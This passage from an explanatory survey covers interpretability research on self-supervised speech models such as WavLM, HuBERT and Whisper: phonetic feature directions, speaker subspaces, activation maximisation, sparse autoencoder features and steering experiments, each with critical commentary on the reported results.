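Comparing behaviour can reveal differences that a regression would hide. Millet and colleagues also had 386 people judge which of two speech sounds a third resembled, and gave their networks the same task. Like the listeners, networks trained on French or English did better on sounds from their own language. However, Millet and colleagues cite other experiments in which wav2vec 2.0 was too sensitive to the removal of some frequency bands and did not respond to speech sounds categorically, as listeners do. The switch from "L" to "R" in de Heer Kloots and Zuidema's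 experiment doesn't contradict this, since even a gradual change must cross the midpoint.

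## Directions in the representation that stand for phonetic features

If a speech network's vectors change gradually from one consonant to another, they may contain a direction along which a sound becomes steadily less like the first consonant and more like the second. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, looked for such directions in the larger versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Their main result is that subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] and adding the vector for [p] gives roughly the vector for [b].

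The idea that a direction can stand for a phonetic feature comes from work on written words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that taking the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". In speech, [d] differs from [t] by voicing, and so does [b] from [p]. If a network represents voicing the same way in both pairs, subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] should give about the same result as subtracting the vector for [p] from the vector for [b].

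### Adding voicing to [p]

Suppose a layer has only three units, and the phones have these made-up vectors:

| Phone | Vector |
|---|---|
| [t] | (0, −1, 2) |
| [d] | (2, 0, 2) |
| [p] | (−1, −1, −2) |
| [b] | (1, 1, −2) |

The difference between [d] and [t] is (2, 1, 0). Adding it to [p] gives

$$(-1,-1,-2)+(2,1,0)=(1,0,-2).$$

The sum differs from [b] in the second unit, but their cosine similarity is still 0.91. The voicing difference changes two units, neither of which is a voicing unit by itself, so researchers speak of a direction. The same sum can also be read as an analogy about place of articulation. Subtracting [t] from [p] gives the change from a tongue-tip closure to a lip closure, and adding that change to [d] gives (1, 0, −2) again. Each set of four phones therefore tests two analogies, which pass or fail together.

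Real vectors are longer (1,024 numbers in the larger WavLM), and every recording of a [b] has a different one. Choi and colleagues averaged the frames of each spoken phone into one vector, drew many instances at random, and checked whether the average similarities came out in this order:

$$\overline{\cos}(b,\ \text{another phone})\;<\;\overline{\cos}(b,\ p+d-t)\;<\;\overline{\cos}(b,\ b').$$

Here $b'$ is another instance of [b]. The sum has to be closer to [b] than a different phone is on average, but not as close as another [b]. The set passes only if the 99% confidence intervals of the averages don't overlap. In the example, the other three phones have an average similarity to [b] of −0.29. If a second [b] has the vector (2, 1, −3), its similarity is 0.98, so the sum's similarity of 0.91 falls in between and the set passes.

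### How demanding the test is

The lower limit is easy to beat. In the example, [p] already has a similarity of 0.33 to [b], so it would pass even with nothing added. The test doesn't measure whether adding the difference brought [p] closer to [b], or whether [b] is the nearest phone to the sum.

Noise makes the test harder than this suggests. Suppose half of each vector's squared length is common to all instances of a phone and the other half is random variation. Two instances of [b] then have a similarity of 0.50. The sum contains the random variation of three recordings, so its similarity to [b] is only 0.35, even if the analogy is perfect on average. Passing is therefore modest evidence for any one analogy, and failing may only mean that the vectors are noisy. Comparing representations is more informative than the percentages themselves.

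The English recordings came from TIMIT, with 630 speakers, and gave 236 sets of four phones. Another 468 sets came from VoxAngeles, a collection of single words in 95 other languages. All three networks had learned from English alone, and 316 of the 468 sets include at least one phone that is not in the English set. The table shows the share of sets that passed at each network's best layer:

| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
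|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

MFCCs are compact spectral summaries, the kind used to make HuBERT's first cluster labels. As Choi and colleagues had predicted, the networks did better than the spectral features. The gap between WavLM and HuBERT on unfamiliar languages is harder to explain. WavLM learned from more varied speech, including spontaneous speech, and had to remove added noise during training, but Choi and colleagues say their results can't isolate the cause of such differences.

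A result in the appendix weakens the comparison. When Choi and colleagues cut each phone out of the recording before computing the MFCCs, instead of afterwards, the MFCC scores rose to 67% for English and 50% for the other languages. Both figures are higher than wav2vec 2.0's, and the second is higher than HuBERT's. The researchers call the scores "surprisingly high" and suspect that the increase comes from adjusting the loudness of each phone separately. Some of the arithmetic evidently holds in the sound itself, which makes sense because the vocal folds add similar low-frequency energy to [b] and [d]. Choi and colleagues also didn't test networks with random weights.

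For the networks, cutting the audio first lowered the scores instead, so their advantage depends on the sounds around the phone.

### Another test, another best layer

On this test, WavLM and HuBERT do best in their last layer and wav2vec 2.0 in the middle, which fits the general layer trends described earlier. Choi and colleagues then used a second measure to compare the differences directly, testing whether [b] − [p] points the same way as [d] − [t] more reliably than differences between mismatched phones do. The networks again scored higher than the spectral features, but their scores varied less from layer to layer and usually peaked in the middle layers, not the last. This measure is less precise than the first because only 36 of the English sets and 112 of the others were usable for it.

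The disagreement may be partly due to cosine similarity's sensitivity to anything all the vectors in a layer share. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0, all the similarities approach 1, even between different phones. Adding the same large vector to every phone's vector would have this effect without changing the differences between phones. The original test would then fail, but a test on the differences would be unaffected. So wav2vec 2.0's upper layers may still have a voicing direction despite their low scores, and WavLM's last layer, which scores high, isn't necessarily the best place to look for one.

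In WavLM, analogies between vowels had an early peak within the first ten layers. For the 95 languages, analogies between consonants peaked later, between layers 10 and 20. Choi and colleagues speculate that consonants take more layers because the evidence for a consonant, such as the [b] of "ba", is spread over neighbouring sounds, whereas the evidence for a vowel is mostly in the vowel itself.

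### Turning voicing up and down

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues tested whether a longer step in the voicing direction gives more voicing. They computed each direction as the average vector of phones that have the feature minus the average vector of phones that lack it. Then they added a multiple of this direction, $v$, to every frame of one phone in a recording:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\lambda v .$$

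They drew $\lambda$ at random between −5 and 5 and repeated this for 3,000 recordings per direction. A vocoder, in this case a separate neural network that they had trained to turn WavLM's last-layer vectors back into sound, produced the edited speech. They then measured how the sound of the edited phone changed as $\lambda$ increased:

| Direction | Applied to | Change in the sound |
|---|---|---|
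| High tongue | Vowels | First formant falls |
| Low tongue | Vowels | First formant rises |
| Tongue far back | Vowels | Second formant falls |
| Rounded lips | Vowels | Second formant falls |
| Voicing | Consonants | Average frequency of the energy falls |
| Stridency (the hiss of [s]) | Consonants | Average frequency of the energy rises |
| Sonority (resonant, as in [l] or [m]) | Consonants | Harmonics get stronger relative to noise |
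| Nasality | Consonants | First formant gets narrower |

The paper reports that every change went in the direction phonetics predicts. Nasality is a doubtful case, because the appendix explains that nasal sounds have a broader first formant, but the table of predictions has the opposite sign.

The sound changed gradually with $\lambda$. For [b], negative values delayed the start of voicing after the lips open, while positive values moved it earlier, and large positive values extended voicing back into the closure. Abramson and Lisker varied the same property, voice onset time, in their artificial syllables, but here a single number controls it. Adding the direction for lip rounding to the vowel [i] lowered its formants, as in a front rounded vowel, although WavLM was trained on English, which has no such vowels.

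The same procedure with MFCCs had little or no effect on the sound, even though MFCCs can do fairly well on the analogy test. The resynthesis is therefore stronger evidence than the analogy test that the networks organise phonetic features in a way the spectrum does not.

The equation in the title simplifies the experiment's method. A direction computed from a single pair of phones, such as [b] and [p], had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the direction computed from all voiced and voiceless consonants. Using about 256 varied examples on each side raised the similarity to nearly 1. The directions for voicing, nasality and sonority also point partly the same way, presumably because nasals such as [m] are voiced and sonorant. Adding voicing therefore also moves a consonant somewhat towards a nasal.

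This intervention acts on the vocoder, because the edit comes after WavLM's last layer and no part of WavLM processes the edited vectors. The vocoder learned which vectors go with voiced sound, and the experiment shows that it uses this direction as a cue for voicing. WavLM itself might fill in hidden speech without using the direction. Testing that requires an edit inside WavLM, which a later section covers. Choi and colleagues used only one vocoder design and warn that some of the behaviour may be specific to it.

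Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, ran into this problem with another vocoder. They moved a low-pitched recording along a direction in WavLM that lowers pitch. Beyond about five standard deviations, the pitch suddenly rose again because the vocoder started adding noise.

A consistent direction also doesn't have to match a linguist's category. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) studied networks they had adapted to recognise words, and found a regular linear relationship between English nouns and verbs and their inflected forms. This relationship reflected regular pairings between words in the English vocabulary, often but not always due to inflection, and didn't directly correspond to units of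 sound or grammar. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one system of phonological features, and that a direction might stand for a consistent phonetic difference that happens to coincide with a feature in that system.

### Three phones in one frame

The first study examined phones one at a time. In the follow-up on context mentioned earlier, Choi and colleagues asked how a single frame can represent several phones and keep them distinct.

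A frame can record the voicing of both the current phone and the previous one without confusing them if it uses a different direction for each. In "obtain", a voiceless [t] follows a voiced [b], and in "football" the order is reversed. Suppose that a frame adds the vector (1, 0) for each voiced phone, whether current or previous. Then the [t] of "obtain" and the [b] of "football" both get (1, 0), and a later layer cannot distinguish the voiced phone from the voiceless one. If the current phone's voicing instead adds (1, 0) and the previous phone's adds (0, 1), the [t] gets (0, 1) and the [b] gets (1, 0). A later layer can then read the current phone's voicing from the first number alone.

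This works because the two directions are orthogonal (at right angles). If the previous phone's voicing added (0.6, 0.8) instead, the first number for the [t] of "obtain" would be 0.6, wrongly indicating some voicing. A later layer could correct for this by subtracting three quarters of the second number from the first. Orthogonality is therefore not strictly necessary, but the correction makes the result noisier.

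Choi and colleagues used the middle frame of each phone to compute separate voicing directions for the current, previous and next phones. They did the same for seven other features and for phones two places away. Directions for the same position had the familiar relationships, such as "high" opposing "low", while directions for different positions were nearly orthogonal. The analogy test also worked for the previous and next phones, though less often. It almost always failed for phones two places away, although their direction vectors were still present, but shorter.

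Near-orthogonality alone is not very surprising, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within 0.06 of zero. It is more interesting that the network represents the voicing of the previous phone separately from the voicing of the current one, and that the same arrangement of features repeats for each position.

WavLM's last layer seems to follow the sequence of phones, so that "previous" means the phone before the current one and not a fixed distance such as "about 80 milliseconds ago", even though the model was not given phone boundaries during training. Choi and colleagues tested this by following the directions across the boundaries that human annotators had marked in TIMIT. When a voiceless phone was followed by a voiced one, the "next phone is voiced" signal fell and the "current phone is voiced" signal rose, and on average the two crossed at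 the marked boundary.

All four of their main results confirmed predictions they had made from the idea of adding vectors. They suggest that the masking task is the mechanism, because a model needs information about the neighbouring vowel to restore a hidden [b], and the hidden frames can come before or after a visible one. In HuBERT and WavLM, the vectors for hidden frames became steadily more similar across layers to the vectors for the same frames when visible. In wav2vec 2.0, this similarity peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell. The pattern fits the explanation, but they haven't tested whether filling the gap depends on the neighbours' directions.

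*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses these directions to recognize phones. Its system measures how far each WavLM frame extends along each feature's direction, then looks up the phone with the best-matching features. It needs less than a minute of transcribed speech and can output phones that don't occur in that speech. To find the boundaries between phones, it also predicts the previous phone's features from the current frame and looks for the moment when the prediction matches the features measured just before.

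On TIMIT, the source of its examples, this system found boundaries less accurately than fully fine-tuned versions of WavLM, scoring 80.0 against 89.6 for the best of them. On VoxAngeles it did better than they did, scoring 75.1 against 66.5. This would be expected if the directions describe speech sounds in general and the fine-tuned networks adapted too closely to English. The comparison slightly overstates how well the directions work, because the system also uses changes in an ordinary spectrogram to find boundaries.

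### Where the speaker's identity is

A frame of "ba" also varies with the speaker. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, reasoned that speaker and phone vary independently because anyone can say any sound, so an efficient network should represent them separately. They tested contrastive predictive coding, the forerunner of wav2vec described earlier, and a related network that predicts future spectrogram frames directly.

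For each of 40 speakers they averaged all the frames, and for each of 39 phones they did the same. They then found the main directions in which the speaker averages differ and the main directions in which the phone averages differ. In the larger contrastive network, each of the top 20 speaker directions had a similarity of 0.13, on average, to the phone direction most like it. The highest value was 0.26. To remove a speaker direction $v$ (of length 1) from a frame $z$, they subtracted the part of the frame that lies along it:

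$$z'=z-(z^\top v)\,v .$$

Removing all 40 speaker directions raised the share of frames in which a linear classifier misidentified the speaker from 0.45% to 82.3%, but its error rate on phones hardly changed, going from 25.2% to 25.4%. Some speaker information survived, since random guessing among 40 people would be wrong 97.5% of the time.

The figure of 0.13 is close to chance. If 39 directions were random in this network's 512 dimensions, the one most similar to a given speaker direction would have a similarity of about 0.11. The speaker and phone directions are therefore about as unrelated as random directions would be. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the top speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned in an untrained copy of the network, so at least in this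 network, training is needed to make them unrelated.

Mohamed and colleagues found high orthogonality in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM as well. But an untrained HuBERT was already somewhat orthogonal in its final layers, so part of the result comes from the design of this type of network. In all the trained models, layers with more orthogonality tended to have higher phone accuracy. How evenly the phone averages were spread over the available directions predicted accuracy better still.

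Liu and colleagues had predicted the orthogonality, but they were puzzled that their contrastive networks encode the speaker at all, since the decoys come from the same speaker as the right answer, as in wav2vec 2.0. Knowing the voice may help the network predict how a particular [a] should sound, because it has to match a real stretch of sound, and an [a] from a deep voice differs from an [a] from a high one. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

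### Rotating one voice into another

If voice and words lie in separate directions, a simple transformation should be able to change one and keep the other. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the sixth layer of the larger WavLM. It paired each frame from one speaker with the most similar frame from another, fitted a single matrix to map the first speaker's frames to the second's, and used a vocoder to turn the converted frames into audio. Whisper mistranscribed 4.9% of the words in the converted speech, compared with 4.3% in the original recordings.

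Kamper and colleagues then restricted the matrix to see how much freedom the conversion needs. They scored the voice by how often a speaker verification program failed to distinguish converted speech from the target speaker's real speech, with an error rate of 50% meaning that it couldn't tell them apart. A full matrix gave 31.8%, and one that can only rotate or reflect the vectors gave 27.7%. Adding the same vector to every frame gave only 7.7%, but it still changed the voice considerably, which surprised them. The words stayed intelligible in every case.

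The proposed explanation is that the words occupy a small subspace with the same structure for every speaker. When the conversion was limited to 16 dimensions, Whisper still got fewer than 4% of characters wrong when transcribing the converted speech. A good match to the target voice required about 100 dimensions.

Janse van Rensburg and colleagues found that, in this kind of split, the dimension along which speakers differ most follows average pitch and gender, while the rise and fall of pitch within a sentence appears in the twelfth content dimension. Large changes to the speaker dimension also made the voice sound like a different gender, but changing pitch through the content dimension did not.

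Finding a subspace that holds all the speaker information is harder. Liu and colleagues saw a sign of this when they took the speaker directions from 251 other people, and removing those directions raised the classifier's error rate to only 65.5%, instead of 82.3%. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested five methods of finding a subspace in layer 11 of HuBERT. The best methods found a phone subspace that contained most of the phone information and left little outside it. But for speakers not used to find the subspace, every method left a lot of speaker information outside it.

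Using 1,172 speakers instead of 40 helped only a little. Allowing more dimensions helped more, but the speaker subspace then also captured phone information. Unlike the phones of a language, voices don't form a fixed set, so a sample of them may never cover all the ways speakers differ. The five methods also gave subspaces with different properties, so it is risky to speak of a single speaker subspace.

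In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed 11 models and found that the larger ones recover speaker information in their deep layers, contrary to the common view that only linguistic content remains there.

### Speaker identity in silence

A network could also store speaker information at particular moments of a recording. In *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022) divided HuBERT's vectors for each recording into ten equal stretches and trained a classifier to identify the speaker from a weighted sum of them. The last stretch always had the largest weight. The same stretch still had the largest weight when they shuffled the stretches of sound before HuBERT processed them, so its position wasn't the reason, and it contained more silence than the others.

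Feng and colleagues report their surprise at how closely silence and accuracy were related. In recordings with less than about 5% silence, accuracy was 30% to 50% lower. They then added a silent stretch, a tenth as long as the recording, and trained the classifier on one stretch at a time:

| Silence added | Accuracy from the silent stretch | Accuracy from the ten original stretches |
|---|---|---|
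| At the front | 49.9% | 33.7% to 41.6% |
| At the end | 53.6% | 35.4% to 43.3% |
| None | – | 41.8% to 44.0% |

The added silence contains none of the speaker's voice, so HuBERT must have moved the speaker information there from other frames. The original stretches also became less informative, especially the one next to the silence. Feng and colleagues conclude that HuBERT collects speaker information from the rest of the recording in silent frames. They had hypothesized that a network stores different kinds of information at different positions to keep them from interfering with each other. A silent frame contains no phone to represent, which would make it a convenient place to store information about the whole recording.

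Silent frames differ little in phonetic content, so a classifier has less irrelevant variation to ignore. This may explain part of the effect, since the classifier could identify the speaker more easily even if the frames contain no more information. It wouldn't explain why the neighbouring speech became less informative. The gain was small when the classifier could use the whole recording. Adding silence at the start raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.4% for the smaller HuBERT and from 73.9% to 74.8% for wav2vec 2.0, and doubling the length of the silence removed the gain.

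Liu and colleagues left silent frames out of their analysis, so their orthogonal directions describe only how speech frames encode the speaker. Nobody in these studies checked whether the speaker information in silent frames lies along the same directions.

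## What single units and sparse features respond to

Finding a voicing direction requires recordings labelled as voiced or voiceless. Researchers don't need these labels if they start from a single unit and look for the recorded or synthesised sounds that activate it most.

### Synthesised sounds

Training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the recordings alone. Activation maximisation does the opposite, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the sound. Every step of the network is differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how a small change in each number of the input $x$ would change a unit's activation $a$. The program then changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the activation fastest,

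$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. The method became well known through DeepDream, which produced strange pictures from image networks. Resnick and Ardila (2016), in *Audio Deepdream*, took first steps towards an audio version, using a network that learned a music task from raw audio.

The simple version of this procedure tends to fail. Networks are sensitive to small changes in the input, so the program can find a sound that strongly excites a unit but differs only inaudibly from the starting sound (Herrmann, 2019, *Immersions*). Researchers therefore make the optimisation harder, so that only a robust pattern strongly excites the unit.

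*Rough experiments in feature audiation* describes how its author did this for wav2vec 2.0:

1. Draw a random coefficient for each frequency.
2. Divide each coefficient by its frequency, which makes the low frequencies stronger.
3. Convert the result to a waveform with an inverse Fourier transform.
4. Shift the waveform slightly in time and add random noise.
5. Run the network on it, and adjust the coefficients to raise the chosen unit's activation at one moment, keep its neighbours' activations low, and favour silence at other times.

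The program repeats steps 2 to 5. The shift and the noise differ each time, so a pattern that excites the unit only at one exact alignment brings no lasting gain. Adjusting frequencies worked better than adjusting samples directly, as others had found for images.

The early main layers produced the faintly speech-like sounds mentioned earlier. The author also tried raising one unit's activation at every moment instead of at a single moment, and heard chaotic textures with some repetition and an eerie human quality. The post includes samples for later layers but doesn't describe them.

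This is weak evidence about wav2vec 2.0. Step 2 gives the sound a spectrum closer to that of natural sound before the network affects it, so that step may account for part of the resemblance to speech. A useful control would be to synthesise sounds for a network with random weights as well, and have listeners judge blind which sounds are more like speech. The method also produces one sound at a time, so it can miss a unit's other preferred sounds. The author lists generating several different sounds per unit as future work.

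Herrmann's network also learned without labels, by contrastive predictive coding, the forerunner of wav2vec described earlier. One version learned from 200 hours of classical piano and another from about 40 hours of house music. Given four seconds of sound, the network had to skip the next four moments, each about 93 milliseconds long, and identify the vectors for the moments after them. The training music strongly affected what the network represented. The project's web page, also titled *Immersions*, reports that a linear classifier could name the composer of a piano clip with 77.5% accuracy from the piano network's output, but only 25.4% from the house network's.

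Herrmann synthesised sounds from silence, noise or an existing clip such as a drum loop. The procedure applied small time shifts and added noise, as in the wav2vec 2.0 experiments, but also changed the pitch slightly and masked random regions of the spectrum. Herrmann built it for live performance and targeted whole regions of the network, such as a layer, more than single units. The results are audio clips, without measurements linking units to musical properties.

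There is even less published work of this kind on WaveNet. The 2021 post thanks Peter Lake for discussing similar experiments with WaveNet and links to his code, but there appears to be no published account of his results. One advantage of applying the method to WaveNet is that a program could synthesise all the sound a unit depends on, since at most 5,116 samples can affect any activation in Hua's network. If one of Hua's pitch-following filter terms really responds to pitch, the sound that excites it most should be periodic, with a period that matches the pitches at which the term is highest.

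### Recorded sounds

A simpler method is to run many recordings through the network and play back the moments when a unit is most active. EllenaR did this in 2023 with 10,000 two-second clips and the smallest Whisper model, which has 39 million weights. EllenaR's post lists the first 50 units of one sublayer in the third of the encoder's four main layers. Judging by ear, EllenaR matched 37 units to a speech sound or group of sounds, such as "m", "w" or "th", and three to noise or a microphone being switched on. The other ten have no description.

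Two of the 37 units responded to more than one sound, which EllenaR noticed only after listening to weaker activations. Unit 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different levels of activation, and unit 3 to a hard "c" and to "g". Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several distinct things.

Sadov repeated the search in 2024 (*Feature Discovery in Audio Models*) and confirmed the table for the strongest activations, but doubted that unit 1 is a good example of polysemanticity. The sounds that activate it less strongly, such as "sh", "ch" and "dr", all resemble "j", so a unit that tracks how likely the current sound is to be a "j" would behave the same way. The same objection applies to unit 3, because a hard "c" and a "g" have the same closure and differ mainly in voicing. A unit that responded to two unrelated sounds, such as "m" and "s", would be a clearer case.

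Sadov considers the negative activations better evidence that these units don't encode sounds in a simple way. Unit 0 was most positive on "m", but also most negative on "m". Unit 1's positive peaks often had a negative dip on either side. The function that Whisper applies to these units may explain both observations. It is called GELU, and it is

$$g(x)=x\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Its output is almost 0 for an input of −4, reaches its lowest value of −0.17 at about −0.75, and rises steadily for positive inputs. Suppose the input to unit 0 climbs from −4 to 4 at the start of an "m" and falls back at the end. The output then dips to about −0.17 just before and just after the peak. The dips Sadov noticed around strong peaks lie between −0.17 and −0.15, at the bottom of this function's range, so they don't require a second meaning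 for the unit.

EllenaR warns that recorded examples can only show sounds that occur in the collection, and wanted to add synthesised sounds for that reason. The 2021 post on wav2vec 2.0 has synthesised sounds but no recorded examples, which it lists as a next step. Nobody seems to have published a table of this kind for wav2vec 2.0.

### From mixed units to sparse features

A layer might have mixed units because it represents more properties than it has units. This idea is called superposition. Suppose a layer with only two units represents three sounds with these vectors:

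| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [m] | 1 | 0 |
| [s] | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| [a] | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither unit responds to only one sound. Unit 2, for example, rises for [s] and falls for [a]. But the directions for the three sounds are 120 degrees apart, so they are easy to distinguish. For a frame of [s], the dot products of its vector with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves (0, 1, 0), which identifies the sound as [s], and multiplying the direction for [s] by that 1 restores the original vector.

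A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from the activations alone. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training makes the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ small. In the example, the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the three directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the same directions, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are zero, and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in $f(x)$ is called a feature.

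The features must be sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time. If [m] and [s] were present together, the sum of their vectors would be (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder would give both features a value of 0.5 instead of 1. This interference gets worse as more features are active. Without sparsity, an autoencoder with more features than inputs could also copy $x$ perfectly using features unrelated to sounds. Designers therefore either penalize the features' total activation or keep only the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero.

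An autoencoder will produce sparse features from any activations, even if the network doesn't organise its information as sparse features, so other tests are needed to show whether the features mean anything. EllenaR trained one on Whisper and heard sounds such as "r", "n" and "p" in several features. Sadov trained another with only 200 features and found that many responded to groups of similar sounds, though one was active at word boundaries, even without a pause.

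Sadov also edited features during transcription. Turning down a feature that responded to "th" removed "th" from several places in the transcript of one recording. In the largest Whisper model, one feature was active at gaps between words where a writer would put a comma, and multiplying it by 100 filled a transcript with commas. These edits suggest that the features can affect Whisper's output, but each used a single recording, and a factor of 100 pushes the network far outside its normal range.

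### Thousands of features from HuBERT and Whisper

Aparin and colleagues' study is the most detailed application of sparse autoencoders to a speech model trained without labels. They trained one autoencoder for each of the 12 main layers of the smaller HuBERT and of Whisper's small version. Each autoencoder turned a layer's 768 units into 6,144 features, with an average of 50 active per frame. The researchers limited the total across each batch rather than the number in each frame, so complicated frames could use more features than simple ones.

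Each autoencoder was trained on about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. HuBERT was trained only on audiobooks. More than half of the frames therefore came from sounds that are rare or absent in HuBERT's training data, and some features may reflect how it responds to unfamiliar input.

The phoneme test described earlier (92% for Whisper, 89% for HuBERT) counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature was named after the frame's phoneme. A feature was named after a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. If four named features are active in a frame and each is right half the time, independently of the others, at least one is right in $1-0.5^4$, or 94%, of frames. The errors of real features aren't independent, but a score near 90% doesn't require features that match phonemes closely.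 Reporting how many of the active named features were wrong would make the result much easier to judge.

One feature in HuBERT's fourth layer detected whispered speech with an F1 score of 0.6, and others in both models responded to laughter, sighs and sneezes. In layer 11 of HuBERT, one feature was active when speech began and another when it ended. Animal sounds and breathing had no reliable feature of their own.

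### How many features recur

If features reflect the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations from a different random start should find most of them again. A match, in the sense used earlier, means that the two features are active together in more than half of the frames in which either is active. Aparin and colleagues report in their abstract, including the published conference version, that over 50% of features stay consistent across random starts. Their own counts for HuBERT support it only in some layers. The table shows how many of the 6,144 features had a match on three kinds of recording:

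| HuBERT layer | Speech | Sound events | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 447 (7%) | 363 (6%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 1,395 (23%) | 1,517 (25%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,537 (41%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 2,725 (44%) | 3,390 (55%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 1,826 (30%) | 2,267 (37%) |

Only three of the fifteen counts exceed half. The claim holds for speech in layers 10 and 12 but not for HuBERT's features in general. In layer 1, over 90% of features depended on the random initialization.

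The percentages could understate the consistency of the features that matter, because the total of 6,144 includes features that are never active. But layer 1 was unstable even within a single run. On speech, only 1,532 of its features matched between an autoencoder halfway through training and the final version, compared with 4,340 in layer 12. The early layers may represent sound more continuously, so that an autoencoder can divide up the representation in many equally good ways, but Aparin and colleagues don't test this explanation. Anyone who finds an interesting feature in an early layer should check whether it appears again after retraining.

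The overlap between HuBERT and Whisper, already small on speech, fell to 6 features on music in the last layer. The strict definition of a match may account for some of this. If one model's feature is active throughout every [s] and the other's is active for only the first 45%, the two don't count as a match, although both respond to [s]. The models can therefore contain the same phonetic information while their autoencoders divide it differently. But two HuBERT autoencoders met the same definition about 18 times as often on speech in the last layer, so the definition alone can't explain the small overlap between HuBERT and Whisper.

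### Erasing the vowel "A"

If an autoencoder separates vowels, removing the features for one vowel should leave the others recognisable. Aparin and colleagues tested this on recordings of five people saying the names of English letters. They ranked HuBERT's last-layer features by how well each separated "A" from the other vowels, then removed them in that order. After each removal, they retrained a linear classifier to see which vowels it could still recognise.

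Erasing "A" almost completely required removing 1,152 features, about 19% of the total. The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features were removed. The features therefore partly separate the vowels, but they are far from one feature per vowel. In text models, other researchers have erased a concept such as an occupation by removing only tens of features.

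The figure of 19% depends heavily on the classifier. Aparin and colleagues used one without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. With the penalty, removing 160 to 400 features (3% to 6%) was enough, fewer than when they removed HuBERT's original units. They prefer the higher figure because a penalised classifier may miss information that is still there. But they acknowledge that the classifier had more features than training examples, which made it numerically unstable without the penalty. Neither figure is precise, because there were only five speakers.

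Recognising a vowel took far fewer features. One or two of the best were enough to tell one vowel from the others with high accuracy. One or two of HuBERT's original units were also enough, so the autoencoder gave no advantage for this task. These results are consistent with each other if the evidence for "A" is spread redundantly over hundreds of features, any of which is enough to identify it. Accent information seems to be spread in the same way, since removing it took about 2,000 features.

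### Steering Whisper away from false speech

Whisper sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain only noise. Aparin and colleagues tried to reduce this by changing feature values while the model ran. Whisper computes the probability that a recording contains no speech, and they counted a false detection when this probability was below 0.5 for a recording without speech.

They trained a classifier to predict false detections from the features and picked the 100 features with the largest weights. Then they shifted each of these by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that made a false detection less likely. With $s$ for the list of shifts, 1 or −1 for the chosen features and 0 for the rest, the edited activations are

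$$x'=W_{\text{dec}}\big(f(x)+\alpha s\big)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The comparison method uses no autoencoder. It adds the difference between the average activations for falsely detected and correctly rejected recordings, with the sign that reduces false detections. The first three rows of the table show the share of non-speech recordings with false detections, and the last shows word errors on ordinary speech:

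| Recordings | Whisper unchanged | Average-difference method | Autoencoder inserted, no shift | 100 features shifted, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musan (music and noise) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| FSD50K (sound events) | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| WHAM | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| LibriSpeech (word errors) | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.5% |

On average, shifting the features cut false detections by about 70%. Passing the activations through the autoencoder, without any shift, accounted for about a quarter of this drop. Most of that effect was on the WHAM recordings, and Aparin and colleagues say it needs further study. Tripling the shift brought false detections close to zero but raised the word error rate to 98.4%, so the edited model could no longer transcribe speech.

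This is the study's only experiment that changes a network and measures the effect on its output. It shows that these 100 features together influence Whisper's decision about whether someone is speaking, but not that they are specific to that decision. Shifting 100 randomly chosen features by the same amount would test that. Aparin and colleagues chose the best settings using the same collections on which they report results, so the 70% is probably somewhat optimistic. HuBERT has no transcript to correct, and the study has no equivalent experiment for it.

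### A few features that follow brain activity

For the comparison with brain recordings mentioned earlier, Aparin and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp many times a second and so responds much faster than fMRI. Each listener heard 15 minutes of audiobook. The model predicts the signal $r$ at one electrode from a feature's activation $s$ at earlier moments:

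$$r(t)=\sum_\tau w(\tau)\,s(t-\tau)+\varepsilon(t).$$

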